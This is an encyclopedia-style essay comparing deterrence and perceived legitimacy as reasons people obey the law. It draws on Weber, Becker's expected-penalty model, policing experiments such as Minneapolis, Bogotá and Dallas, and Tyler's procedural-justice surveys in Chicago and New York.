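# Legitimacy and Deterrence as Grounds of Compliance with Law

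## Why people obey rules and why the reason matters

Compliance with law is conduct that conforms to a legal rule, whatever the motive. Economists, psychologists, sociologists and legal scholars disagree about how much of it rests on fear of punishment and how much on a belief that the authorities have a right to command. The disagreement matters in practice because a government that wants more compliance can spend money on inspectors and penalties, or it can try to act in ways that make people willing to obey. Knowing which works better, and for how long, would help it choose.

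A driver reaches a stop sign late at night. She can see that both roads are empty, but she stops anyway. She may suspect that a police car is waiting out of sight. She may think that the state has the right to make traffic rules and that she ought to follow them, even the silly ones. She may stop at every stop sign out of habit, without thinking. She may believe that a full stop protects cyclists, and would stop even without the sign. Or she may dislike the rule and distrust the people who made it, but stop because it has never seemed to her that someone in her position could do anything else. An observer would see the same behaviour in every case.

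The hidden police car is an example of deterrence, which means preventing violations through the threat of punishment. Writers on deterrence distinguish the certainty of punishment, meaning the chance that the authorities catch and punish a violation, from its severity. The driver who defers to the state's right to make rules shows what researchers call perceived legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to obedience. The driver who sees no alternative shows resigned acquiescence, since she neither calculates penalties nor accepts the authority as rightful. Others obey out of habit or because they morally agree with the rule. Real drivers presumably obey for several of these reasons at once.

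### Legitimacy as a belief and as a right

The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) that people's motives for obeying range from simple habit to the purely rational calculation of advantage, and that people may also submit "from individual weakness and helplessness because there is no acceptable alternative". He thought that custom, self-interest, affection and ideals, even together, did not give a ruler a reliable enough base, and that there was normally a further element, the belief in legitimacy. People might hold that belief because the rulers came to office under valid rules, because the order was ancient and sacred, or because they were devoted to an exceptional leader. The authority of a stop sign rests on the belief in valid rules. The driver owes obedience to an impersonal legal order, and to a police officer only within the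 limits of the office.

Weber also defined obedience as following a command because one is formally obliged to, whatever one thinks of its content. This distinguishes the driver who defers to the state from the one who worries about cyclists. The second driver agrees with this rule, but we can infer little from that about whether she will follow the next one.

Whether people believe an authority is legitimate is a separate question from whether they are right. The essay *Critical Responsiveness* considers both why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should. Philosophers mostly work on the second question. On one widely held view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), a state has effective authority if it claims the right to rule and enough people go along with the claim, but it has legitimate authority only if it really holds that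 right. So a regime could use propaganda to gain strong perceived legitimacy without having any right to rule. A regime could also have that right while members of an oppressed minority, unlike their neighbours, don't believe it does. Research on compliance measures the belief, so a finding that perceived legitimacy raises compliance leaves open whether the authority deserves it.

The most popular explanation for the belief is procedural justice, meaning fairness in how authorities make decisions and treat people, as distinct from the fairness of the outcomes. A driver might accept a ticket more readily from an officer who listens to her, explains the charge and tickets everyone else who did the same. The distinction is clear in theory but harder to find in people's answers. In *Beyond group engagement*, Pehrson, Devaney and colleagues (2017) asked 819 pupils aged 14 to 16 in Northern Ireland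 about the police, with separate questions on respectful treatment, fair decisions and equal enforcement of the law. The correlations among the three all exceeded .85, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The pupils seem to have held one general opinion about whether the police were fair, so it is risky to credit an effect to fair procedure alone.

### Obeying an authority and helping it

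The same survey measured compliance and cooperation separately. Compliance meant how likely the pupils were to commit minor crimes and anti-social acts, while cooperation covered things like reporting a crime or an accident to the police. Pupils who felt more obliged to obey the police tended to cooperate more and break the law less, with correlations close to .4 in size for both. But cooperation and law-breaking were only weakly correlated with each other, at −.20, which suggests that many young people obey the law yet would not report a crime to the police.

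People's reasons for obeying the law matter partly because they affect whether people cooperate with the police. Suppose a driver who obeys stop signs sees another car hit a cyclist at a junction and leave, and the police need witnesses. Neither fear of a traffic fine nor a habit of stopping at signs gives her a reason to come forward. The police can punish a motorist who runs a stop sign, but they can hardly punish everyone who claims to have seen nothing. She may well call if she sees the police as a rightful authority acting for people like her, but if she obeys out of resignation, she will probably stay silent.

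If the town withdraws its patrols, a driver who stopped out of fear should begin to roll through the stop sign, though perhaps only after some weeks, because her estimate of the risk has to fall first. Compliance from habit should last longer, and compliance from a sense of duty longer still, as long as people keep the belief it rests on. Resigned acquiescence is the hardest to predict. It may look stable for years and then end quickly once people see others disobey and get away with it.

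If the council puts a stop sign where every resident thinks it pointless, moral agreement gives them no reason to stop. Fear of punishment is as effective as it is elsewhere, provided that the police enforce the new sign as strictly as others. Perceived legitimacy should be most valuable to a government when a rule is unpopular like this, because people who accept the council's right to make rules can be willing to obey one they disagree with.

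Even a ruler who depends on fear needs guards and officials, and has to consider whether they obey willingly. Weber observed that a ruler can drop the pretence of legitimacy towards helpless subjects, but he thought that material interest alone made for an unstable bond between a ruler and his staff.

### Why observed obedience does not reveal the motive

For *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, Johannes Feest sat in a parked car near three junctions in Berkeley, California, early in 1967 and recorded how drivers behaved at stop signs. Of the 72 drivers who faced cross traffic, 78% came to a full stop, compared with 15% of the 169 who faced none. The samples were small, but the gap is large, and it undermined an older result. In 1934 the psychologist Floyd Allport had published a figure of 75.5%, which at least one textbook reprinted as evidence that most people conform to rules. Allport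 had counted only drivers who faced cross traffic, many of whom were presumably stopping to avoid a collision.

Removing the cross traffic does not isolate a motive either. Among drivers with a passenger, 21% made a full stop, compared with 10% of those driving alone, which Feest took as a sign of social pressure. Some 62% of drivers rolled through very slowly, and they may have thought this satisfied the rule as everyone understood it. Feest used "compliance" more narrowly than usual, only for people who knew the rule and intended to conform. But this included both people who feared sanctions and people who accepted the rule, so his 15% figure does not separate the two motives. He wrote that the ideal design would compare the same junction before and after a sign went up, but the city had no new signs planned.

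The obvious way to find out why people obey rules is to ask them. *The People versus Behavioral Science* (Reinders Folmer, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) used answers that 3,326 Dutch adults gave in May 2021 about social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic. It drew on five families of theory: rational choice (costs, benefits and punishment), social norms, legitimacy, people's capacity to follow the rule, and their opportunities to break it. Participants rated how much each of 13 mechanisms influences compliance in general. They also reported their own distancing and circumstances, so the researchers could compare popular opinion with the correlations between circumstances and distancing in the same sample.

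| Mechanism | Average lay rating of its influence (1 to 7) | Correlation with people's own reported compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Being practically able to keep a distance | 5.46 | .66 |
| Moral agreement with the rule | 5.42 | .61 |
| Seeing the rule as effective and proportional | 5.36 | .58 |
| Seeing the virus as a threat | 5.63 | .51 |
| Seeing others comply | 5.38 | .43 |
| General duty to obey the law | 5.20 | .35 |
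| Punishment | 4.41 | .06 for likelihood, −.04 for severity |

Participants ranked deterrence last, and the correlations roughly support this. Across all 13 mechanisms, the participants' ranking and the ranking by correlation agreed closely, with a rank correlation of .81. This agreement is based on participants' average ratings, and individuals may have been much poorer judges. The average ratings were also above the midpoint of the scale for every mechanism, including those that hardly mattered.

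The table is weak evidence against deterrence because few participants expected a penalty (the average was 2.83 out of 7), so the survey could not show much about the effect of a credible threat. Reinders Folmer and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which more than half of participants considered punishment a highly effective way to change behaviour, so the low rating may be particular to social distancing. The strongest correlation, between ability and compliance, may be inflated because the questions about both covered the same nine everyday situations, and a person who keeps her distance in a shop will probably also report that she can. The evidence for legitimacy is also less clear than it first appears. The researchers group moral agreement with the duty to obey, but agreement with this particular rule was much more strongly correlated with compliance than the general sense of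 duty was, and only the duty resembles Weber's concept of legitimacy.

Survey respondents may also not know their own motives, or may prefer to report flattering ones. And a survey taken at one moment cannot establish which of two related things causes the other. Pehrson and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own results, bad encounters may lower young people's opinion of the police, but a low opinion may also affect how young people remember an encounter.

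Laboratory games avoid this problem by controlling the motives directly. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran a set of online experiments with 14,034 participants that closely resembles the empty junction. Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finish line. Participants started with 20 units of money, worth one dollar, and lost one unit every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. The instructions stated the rule, which was to wait for green, and made clear that the fastest route earned the most. In the basic version, nobody punished violations, no other participant watched, and waiting helped no one. Between 55% and 70% waited anyway, giving up about half their possible earnings.

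The researchers then added motives one at a time, for separate groups. With no added motive, 55% of participants waited at the light. This rose to 61% when jumping the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. When violators also faced a 10% chance of losing all their earnings, 62% waited, and when that chance was 90%, 78% did. A strong threat therefore clearly increased obedience, but most participants waited without one. Some of this obedience depended on what other people did or thought. When Gächter and colleagues asked participants what they would do if few or many others followed the rule, or approved of following it, only about 23% chose to obey in every case.

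A game of this kind cannot reproduce life under a government, because the rule was arbitrary, the stakes were small, and the authority was an experimenter with whom the participants had no history. Some participants may have waited because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. The researchers accept this, but reply that rules are by nature demands, so responding to a demand is what they were studying. Nearly all the participants were American workers on one online platform, and the exact percentages are specific to that setting.

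Two other methods study real rules. In a field trial, an authority assigns treatments at random. A tax office might send a warning about audits to some firms and a polite explanation to others, and then compare what they pay. Because the assignment is random, a difference in payment that is too large to be luck must come from the letters. The reason a letter worked can remain unclear, since a polite letter also reminds its reader that the tax office is paying attention. A natural experiment uses a change that researchers did not arrange, such as a police strike or a new camera. It can cover harsher penalties and longer periods than any researcher could impose, but other things may change at the same time. Feest's missing stop sign would have been a natural experiment, and it would have shown the effect of the sign but not whether drivers feared a ticket or respected the rule. Strong conclusions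 about motives usually require consistent results from several of these methods.

### Three positions and a common claim

There are three competing explanations for this evidence. The deterrence view, formalized by the economist Gary Becker, is that people comply when the expected penalty outweighs the gain from breaking the law. The legitimacy view is that people comply because they think the authority is entitled to obedience, and that they come to think so when it treats them fairly. The best-known support for this view comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's surveys. The political scientist Margaret Levi's theory of quasi-voluntary compliance is that people choose to comply as long as the government keeps its bargains and others do their share, with penalties for those who refuse.

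Supporters of fair treatment often add that control based on fairness costs less and lasts longer than control based on fear, because willing people largely police themselves, while threats work only as long as someone watches and punishes. The claim about durability goes back at least to Weber, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that faith in a social order produces more stable conduct than self-interest or habit does. *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), a University of Amsterdam summary of the traffic-light experiments, more cautiously suggests that governments and organisations may get further by fostering respect for rules and common values than by punishment alone.

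The experiments do not establish this claim about cost and durability. They did not compare a fair authority with an unfair one or assign a cost to enforcement, and each participant finished within a few rounds. The claim may still be true, but it remains a hypothesis. Training officers, holding hearings and hearing appeals also cost money, and researchers can learn how long either kind of control lasts only if they keep observing people after the patrols or the courteous treatment stop.

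## The deterrence view

In September 1944 German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes, whose rates depend heavily on visible policing, rose sharply, while crimes such as fraud changed less. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in his 2017 research review *Deterrence*, cites this as an example of the most convincing kind of evidence on policing, because the police were removed for a reason unrelated to the crime rate. Robbery was still illegal and Danes' opinion of it was presumably the same, so the main thing that had changed was the chance of arrest. A country under wartime occupation is an unusual place to study everyday compliance, but the case illustrates the deterrence view's central claim that much compliance depends on a credible threat and may disappear when the threat does.

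### From Beccaria to Becker

The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that the certainty of punishment prevents crime better than its severity. He thought people fear even a small harm if they cannot avoid it, whereas the hope of escape weakens their fear of a terrible one. A penalty therefore needs to outweigh the appeal of the crime only slightly, after allowing for the chance of escape and the loss of the expected gain. Beccaria considered any further severity useless and tyrannical. He thought it could even lead to more crime, since a man who already faces a dreadful punishment may commit further crimes to avoid it. He also believed that people get used to cruelty, so that after a hundred years of it, breaking on the wheel frightens them no more than prison once did. Beccaria wanted punishment to be prompt as well, which he thought both more just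 and more useful.

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham expressed this in arithmetic. His first rule in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) was that a punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, and he added that it must be larger if it is uncertain or slow to arrive. *The Rationale of Punishment* gives the example of a crime that brings in £10 and carries a one-in-two chance of punishment. A £10 penalty then deters the offender only as much as a certain loss of £5, so the penalty must rise to £20. For habitual crimes such as counterfeiting, where a conviction usually follows many undetected offences, Bentham wanted the penalty to cover the earlier profits too. But he also thought that punishment was itself an evil and that the state should use no more of it than it needed. Uniform harshness was a particular danger because burglars who face the same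 penalty for theft as for theft and murder have a reason to kill the witness.

Critics objected then, as they do now, that people in the grip of a passion do not calculate. Bentham answered that everyone calculates, some less exactly than others, and that people do so most when driven by greed, the passion he thought society had most to fear from. He thought religion and public opinion could also do much to keep people honest, but a legislator cannot fix their strength as he can fix a fine, so he has to set the penalty as if they would contribute nothing. This is still a strong reason for building enforcement around sanctions, since a government can decide next year's speeding fine but not how ashamed drivers will be of speeding.

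Gary Becker restated the theory in 1968 in the terms that economists use for any other choice. According to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the original article, a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Criminals have different costs and benefits from other people, but the same basic motivation. In the simplest version, where everything has a money value and the person is indifferent to risk, he offends when:

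benefit > probability of punishment × cost of punishment

Suppose a builder saves 20 by dumping a load of rubbish illegally, the fine is 100, and inspectors catch one dumper in ten. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the builder's expected profit from dumping is 10. The council can remove that profit by doubling either the fine to 200 or the chance of detection to 20%. Either change raises the expected penalty to 20, and the builder breaks even. Economists later applied the same calculation to tax evasion.

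For the council, however, doubling the chance of detection means paying for more inspectors, whereas a larger fine costs almost nothing to impose and brings in revenue. A council that wanted to save money could cut detection to 1%, raise the fine to 2,000 and keep the same expected penalty. By this logic it should go further, to a tiny chance of a ruinous fine. Becker thought such savings might explain why Britain and America in the 18th and 19th centuries tended to punish criminals severely but convicted few of them.

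He did not recommend this policy in general. For one thing, judges and juries may refuse to convict if the penalty is extreme. For another, the fine and the chance of detection are interchangeable only for people who are indifferent to risk. Becker's full formula for the expected utility of an offence is:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is what the offender gains, f is the punishment in money terms, p is the probability of conviction, and U is the value the offender puts on each outcome. A 10% chance of losing 200 and a 20% chance of losing 100 both cost 20 on average, but the first is the bigger gamble. People who dislike gambles will find it more frightening than the second, and people who enjoy them will find it less so. Judges had long said that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the sentence, and early statistical work on seven serious crimes in American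 states mostly supported them. In the model, this implies that offenders on balance like risk. The state then does better with a substantial chance of conviction and a limited penalty than with a tiny chance and a huge penalty.

Becker also allowed for motives other than fear. His model includes a catch-all variable that covers, among other things, wages in legal work and a person's willingness to break the law. He also accepted that education might make people more law-abiding. The model predicts only that, with these factors held constant, a higher probability of punishment or a heavier penalty will reduce crime, so evidence that many people obey for other reasons does not refute it.

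### Why certainty and severity are not interchangeable

Certainty of punishment can matter more than severity even if offenders don't enjoy risk, though they may well enjoy it. An arrested person faces disapproval from friends and family, and may lose a job, before any court passes sentence. Nagin notes that these informal sanctions may far exceed the legal penalty and probably depend more on the arrest than on the sentence. For example, the builder caught dumping might also lose 50 in business from customers who hear about it.

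| Policy | Expected cost with the fine alone | Expected cost if detection also loses him 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, fine of 100 | 10 | 15 |
| 10% chance, fine of 200 | 20 | 25 |
| 20% chance, fine of 100 | 20 | 30 |

Doubling the chance of detection raises the builder's expected loss more than doubling the fine does, because it doubles the expected loss from every consequence of being caught, including lost business. Losing the expected gain, which Beccaria discusses, is another such consequence. If the council makes the builder take his rubbish back, detection costs him the 20 he had saved as well as the fine.

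A prison term, unlike a fine, is served over time. Becker treated its cost as the discounted sum of lost earnings and lost freedom, so later years count for less than earlier ones. For a person with a discount rate of 10% a year, doubling a ten-year sentence raises its cost by only about 39%. At 30% a year, which might be realistic for an impulsive young man, the increase is about 7%. Doubling the chance of receiving the original sentence doubles the expected cost at either rate.

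Delaying punishment should weaken a threat for the same reason, as Bentham assumed. But Nagin points out that the theory is clear only for fines. Everyone gains by paying a fine later, whereas a person facing prison might reasonably want to get it over with. Researchers have studied the speed of punishment much less than its certainty or severity, partly because speed is hard to measure.

A longer sentence can deter only people who have heard of it and think it might happen to them. Tom Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) cites an estimate that a risk of punishment below about 30% has little or no influence on behaviour. The traffic-light game of Gächter and colleagues roughly fits this, since only the 90% threat made much difference. The threshold must vary, but if offenders treat a small risk as no risk, a harsher sentence for a crime that the police rarely solve will achieve very little.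 *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) criticises most studies for examining certainty alone, although any real punishment also has some severity and some speed, and the effect of each may depend on the others.

Nagin's conclusion is narrower than Beccaria's. Punishment follows a crime only if the police make an arrest, a prosecutor brings the case, the court convicts and the judge imposes a penalty. If the police arrest 20% of burglars, half of those arrests end in conviction and half of the convictions lead to jail, a burglar has a 5% chance of jail. Making jail mandatory after conviction would double this to 10%, and so would arresting 40% of burglars. Both reforms make punishment more certain, but nearly all the research concerns the chance of arrest. Nagin therefore concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment, and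 that the evidence on certainty does not show whether mandatory prison terms deter anyone.

Arrests depend partly on the public's help. Bentham observed that people withhold this help when they are dissatisfied with the law, which makes punishment less certain and crime more frequent.

### What long sentences do

Long sentences may reduce crime even if they deter no one, because a prisoner cannot burgle houses. Criminologists call this incapacitation. "General deterrence" is the effect of a threat of punishment on everyone who might offend, and "specific deterrence" is the effect of a punishment on the later conduct of the person punished.

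There is little evidence that prison has a specific deterrent effect. In a 2009 review, Nagin and two colleagues found that prison either made no difference to reoffending or slightly increased it, compared with penalties such as probation. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* likewise reports no evidence that a harsher experience of prison makes people less likely to offend again. Incapacitation prevents some crime, but Tyler cites an estimate of only about 6%, since somebody else often takes over the criminal opportunity, as when a new drug dealer replaces one in prison. Long terms also keep people in prison past the age when they are most dangerous. Among released American prisoners, the three-year rearrest rate for violent crime was 56% lower for those aged 40 or over than for those aged 24 or under.

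Early research on general deterrence compared crime and imprisonment across American states. It could not separate deterrence from incapacitation, or show whether punishment affected crime or crime affected punishment. Nagin relies instead on five later studies. The one most favourable to long sentences concerns California's "three strikes" law, under which people with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people with two such convictions to people who had one and had been tried for a second such offence but convicted of a lesser one. The groups were similar in age, race and time spent in prison. Those facing the third-strike sentence had arrest rates about 20% lower.

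That is a real effect, although people were not assigned to the groups at random, and those who escaped a second strike may have differed in ways the data did not record. Helland and Tabarrok also calculated that the long prison terms probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented would have.

Other studies found no clear effect. In Florida, young offenders move from juvenile to adult court at 18, where they face much heavier penalties. Their character doesn't change overnight, so a sudden drop in offending at 18 would be good evidence of deterrence. David Lee and Justin McCrary found only a tiny drop in individual crime records, far from statistically significant. Ignorance of the law doesn't seem to fully explain this. In a national survey, Randi Hjalmarsson found that young men's estimates of their chance of jail for stealing a car rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points when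 they reached the age of majority, with no convincing change in their behaviour. Teenagers may be unusually impatient, and an older person considering fraud might respond more to a long sentence. But a study of Richmond, Virginia, which threatened adults with longer federal sentences for gun crimes, also found no apparent deterrent effect.

A short and nearly certain penalty can work much better. In a randomised trial, David Weisburd and two colleagues compared ways of making people pay overdue court fines. The imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay, an effect they called "the miracle of the cells". Nagin remarks that they did not call it the miracle of certainty, because a certain penalty still has to be unpleasant enough to matter. He infers from the five studies that severity has diminishing returns, so a short jail term in place of none can change behaviour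 a good deal, but adding years to an already long sentence changes it very little.

### More police and better-placed police

Most of the evidence that certainty deters crime comes from policing. Cities often hire police in response to crime, so simple comparisons can make police look useless or even harmful. The better studies are natural experiments, like the Danish case. In Washington, D.C., the terrorism alert level rose four times between March 2002 and July 2003, and police presence around the National Mall reportedly rose by half each time. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok found significantly less crime there during the alerts. In Cincinnati, after a white officer killed an unarmed black man in 2001 and riots followed, the police made fewer arrests for minor offences, and crime rose substantially.

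The most precise figure comes from Dallas. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) reports that the economist Sarit Weisburd used records of the exact position of the city's patrol cars throughout 2009. Officers often leave their assigned area to answer a call elsewhere, and these absences have little to do with the amount of crime in the area they leave. She found that a 10% reduction in police presence at a location led to a 7% increase in crime there.

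Police can prevent crime by catching offenders or by standing where a potential offender will see them. Nagin calls officers in the second role sentinels and considers them the main source of deterrence from policing. Faster responses to emergency calls, by contrast, do not seem to help the police catch more offenders, perhaps because most people call well after the crime. If Nagin is right, the number of arrests per crime is a poor measure of deterrence, since a well-guarded street may have neither crimes nor arrests.

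Hot spots policing is the most thoroughly tested way of using police as sentinels. Crime is concentrated in a small number of places. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Sherman and Weisburd (1995), in *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"*, randomly assigned 55 of 110 such places to extra patrols for one year, which gave them about twice the police presence of the others. Calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%, and over 7,542 hours of observation, observers saw half as much disorder at the places with extra patrols. The observations are valuable because the number of calls depends partly on whether residents choose to call.

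According to CrimeSolutions' *Minneapolis Hot Spots Experiment*, a profile on a US Justice Department website, the difference in patrols between the trial's two groups broke down in summer, when calls peaked and officers took holidays. The experiment ran as designed for only about six and a half months. A new dispatch system then caused errors in the autumn data. Sherman and Weisburd analysed four periods to deal with these problems, and the results were much the same.

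Many police forces have since repeated the experiment in some form. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests, 62 of which showed notable reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small but statistically significant, and it was smaller in the 27 randomised studies than in the rest. Beyond street crime, police roadblocks against drunk driving in Rajasthan, India, reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%. In Buffalo, New York, however, recorded crime rose where the police set up traffic roadblocks, possibly because the officers there discovered more of it.

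The average effect is small, but its size depends on how it is calculated. *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?* (2026) argues that Cohen's d, the usual measure of effect size, is misleading for studies that count crimes at places. Across 60 tests, Cohen's d implied a reduction of about 8.1%, while a measure based on the relative change in crime counts gave 16%. The larger figure is probably better because its measure suits the data, but it comes from recalculating the results of existing studies rather than from new trials.

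These programmes may not work through fear, since some of them also cleaned up derelict places or arrested known offenders, which could reduce crime by removing opportunities or by incapacitation. In a Philadelphia trial included in the review by Braga and colleagues, the police department sent marked cars to high-crime areas in some districts and unmarked cars in others. Property crime fell by 31% in the districts with marked cars, compared with districts that had no extra patrols, but did not change significantly in those with unmarked cars. Officers in unmarked cars can make arrests just as well, so the visibility of the marked cars seems to have reduced property crime, as deterrence predicts. The evidence is thin, because the trial covered only 20 districts under four conditions, and neither kind of patrol reduced violent crime.

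A more serious doubt is whether patrols simply move crime elsewhere. The 2019 review found that, on average, nearby streets benefited from the patrols too, but the largest trial suggests otherwise. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) worked with the city of Bogotá, which randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. The direct effects were modest, and crime, especially property crime, appeared to move to neighbouring streets. In the working paper, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) calculated that the two policies together could not have reduced total crime by more than 2–3%, although they also found signs of a 5% citywide fall in homicide and rape.

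The patrol trial in Bogotá fits poorly with the usual account of who responds to threats. Tyler writes that deterrence works for crimes with an economic motive, such as burglary, but not for crimes committed in the heat of the moment. In Bogotá, thieves did respond to the patrols, but apparently by moving to nearby streets, as a calculating offender would. Violent crime may have fallen without moving elsewhere, perhaps because people who lose their temper don't look for an unpatrolled street before they attack. The estimate for violence is only suggestive. Still, the trial shows why a fall in crime on patrolled streets is not enough to prove that a city has become safer.

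Threats can also target people instead of places. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, the police called gang members to meetings and warned them that any serious violence would bring every available legal penalty on the whole gang, including prosecution for unrelated drug offences. Such programmes, known as focused deterrence, combine certainty with severity. Braga, Turchan and Weisburd (2026), in *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, reviewed 50 evaluations and found an average crime reduction of 23%, or 16% in the nine randomised trials. These are large effects, but crediting the whole 16% to the threat would be a mistake, because the programmes also offer social services and involve the local community. The review calls for more research into which components reduce crime.

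### Perceived and actual risk

Deterrence theorists have long acknowledged that a threat works only through what people believe about it. Bentham wrote that a punishment's value as an example comes entirely from the idea people have of it, while all the harm comes from the punishment itself. He concluded that the state should look for ways to make a penalty seem larger, such as solemn ceremony, before making the penalty itself heavier.

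But Tyler reports that perceived risk often differs widely from actual risk, and that law enforcement depends heavily on people overestimating their chance of getting caught. This helps a government that cannot afford to watch everyone, but it makes compliance fragile, because people can learn the actual risk. Tyler gives the example of a publicised crackdown on drunk driving, which H. Laurence Ross described in 1982. Drunk driving fell at first, but returned to its earlier level as drivers gradually realised that the police were unlikely to catch them even during the crackdown.

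Real patrols can lose their effect too. In an experiment with foot patrols in violent parts of Philadelphia, Sorg, Haberman and colleagues found that in beats police staffed for 22 weeks, the deterrent effect faded before the patrols ended. Offenders may have learned when officers came and went, or how rarely officers arrested anyone.

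## The legitimacy view

Tom Tyler argues that most people obey the law even where the police cannot watch them, because they think they ought to. He also argues that the police and courts can strengthen this sense of duty by using their power fairly, even when people get nothing they want from them.

### From fair treatment to compliance

According to the theory, fair procedures lead people to see an authority as legitimate, which makes them feel a duty to obey it, and this duty leads them to comply with its rules. Suppose an officer stops a driver for speeding, listens to her explanation and gives her a ticket anyway. If she thinks he treated her fairly, the theory predicts that she will become a little more convinced that the police are entitled to enforce the law, and will drive more slowly next week on a road with no police. She might also stop parking illegally, since she feels a duty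 to obey the law in general, not just the speed limit.

Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), like Weber, distinguish this duty from agreement with the content of a law in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*. They think a diverse society needs it, since many people see nothing wrong with downloading music illegally, and Americans are divided over abortion and school prayer. They also acknowledge that people who let an authority replace their own judgment may obey an order to harm someone, as many participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments believed they were doing.

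Psychologists had connected procedures with obedience before Tyler. In the 1930s Kurt Lewin found that people with a democratic leader kept following his instructions when he was not there to supervise them. In the 1970s John Thibaut and Laurens Walker studied courtroom procedures in the laboratory, but they measured people's satisfaction with a decision, not whether people thought the judge had a right to make it. Legal scholars doubted that laboratory results applied to real courts, so Tyler and others began interviewing people who had dealt with real judges and police officers.

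Tyler's short essay *Obeying the Law in America* (2001) describes one such group, people who had gone to traffic court in Chicago. Judges there often dismissed the case of anyone who turned up, reasoning that coming to court was punishment enough for a minor offence. These people paid no fine and had no record, but Tyler consistently found them angry. They had come to present their evidence and get a decision on it, and no one had listened. Some were perhaps just annoyed at losing a morning, but if people cared only about outcomes, they should have been pleased.

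Tyler's research points to four things that people look for in a procedure. An authority could offer all four and still refuse everything a person asks for. The first is voice, the chance to tell their side before the authority decides. A driver has voice if the officer hears her explanation before writing the ticket, and residents have it if the police consult them on where to set up speed traps. Neutrality means that officials apply the same rules to everyone, rely on facts and are open about their reasons. Respect means that they are courteous and respect people's rights. Trustworthy motives are the hardest to observe, because the driver has to infer from the officer's conduct whether he sincerely wants to do right by her. He can help by acknowledging her concerns and explaining why he can't act on them.

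People have an obvious reason to want a hearing that might change the result. Tyler and colleagues think they also value fair treatment as a sign of their standing in a group. A police officer represents society, so a driver he humiliates may conclude that society does not count her as a full member with the same rights as others. If he is respectful, she can expect the authorities to take her seriously when she needs help. This expectation is partly self-interested. Tyler and colleagues concede that concern for status is an incentive in a broad sense, but they argue that a theory limited to fines and prison terms omits it.

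This account also suggests that police politeness has a limited effect on whether people see an encounter as fair. Tyler and colleagues report that young people whose first dealings with the police were repeated stops saw later encounters as unfair however the officers behaved. They considered the stops themselves unfair, so an officer's politeness could do little to change their view.

### The Chicago study

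The study that made Tyler's theory well known began in the spring of 1984 with telephone interviews of a random sample of 1,575 people in Chicago. Tyler re-interviewed 804 of them a year later and published the results in 1990 in the book *Why People Obey the Law*.

Tyler asked people how far they complied with everyday laws and compared their answers with three possible motives. The first was the risk they saw of being caught and punished. The second was morality, meaning how far the law agreed with their own sense of right and wrong. The third was perceived legitimacy, which he measured by combining their sense of obligation to obey the law with their support for the police and courts. Morality had the strongest influence on compliance, followed by legitimacy and then perceived risk.

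Tyler's theory therefore centres on legitimacy for a practical reason, not because legitimacy had the largest effect. In *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of Tyler's book, Hamilton (1991) explains that Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can change it more easily than people's moral views. A police chief can tell officers to explain their decisions but can do little about what residents think of marijuana.

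The second round of interviews let Tyler see whether people's views changed after they had dealt with the police or courts. For this he used only people with a personal stake in the encounter (not jurors, for example), 652 in the first round and 291 in the second. Hamilton considered the repeated interviews the study's great strength, since nobody could ethically assign people to good or bad experiences with the police, though later researchers did find ways to run field experiments. But she warned that Tyler's statistical models were "theories, not facts". Several models can fit the same answers equally well, and the most complex ones in the book relied on the smallest samples. She thought the results from those models most needed replication.

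### Two surveys in New York

Sunshine and Tyler (2003), in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, tested the theory again in New York City. In the spring and summer of 2001, when relations between the police and the public were poor, they mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of registered voters. Only 22% responded, and the analysis used 483 of the replies. A telephone survey in the summer of 2002 had a response rate of 64% and produced 1,653 interviews.

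Respondents said how often they followed rules on parking, litter, noise, traffic, stolen goods, shoplifting and drugs such as marijuana. They also said how willing they were to cooperate with the police, for example by reporting a crime, and how much power they thought the police should have. The table gives standardised regression coefficients. The .22 in the first row means that respondents who scored one standard deviation higher in perceived legitimacy were on average .22 standard deviations higher in compliance, with the other factors in the analysis held constant.

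| Outcome | Legitimacy, 2001 | Risk of punishment, 2001 | Legitimacy, 2002 | Risk of punishment, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the law | .22 | .18 | .14 | .06 |
| Cooperation with the police | .30 | not significant | .26 | .16 |
| Support for police powers | .40 | not significant | .35 | .07 |

In 2001, legitimacy predicted compliance only slightly more strongly than risk did. Sunshine and Tyler also fitted a fuller model that corrected for measurement error, in which the coefficients were nearly equal, at .25 for legitimacy and .23 for risk. The gap was wider in 2002, but both coefficients were smaller. The 2001 risk scale covered the chance of punishment, its severity and how much the police would care, whereas the 2002 scale covered only the chance.

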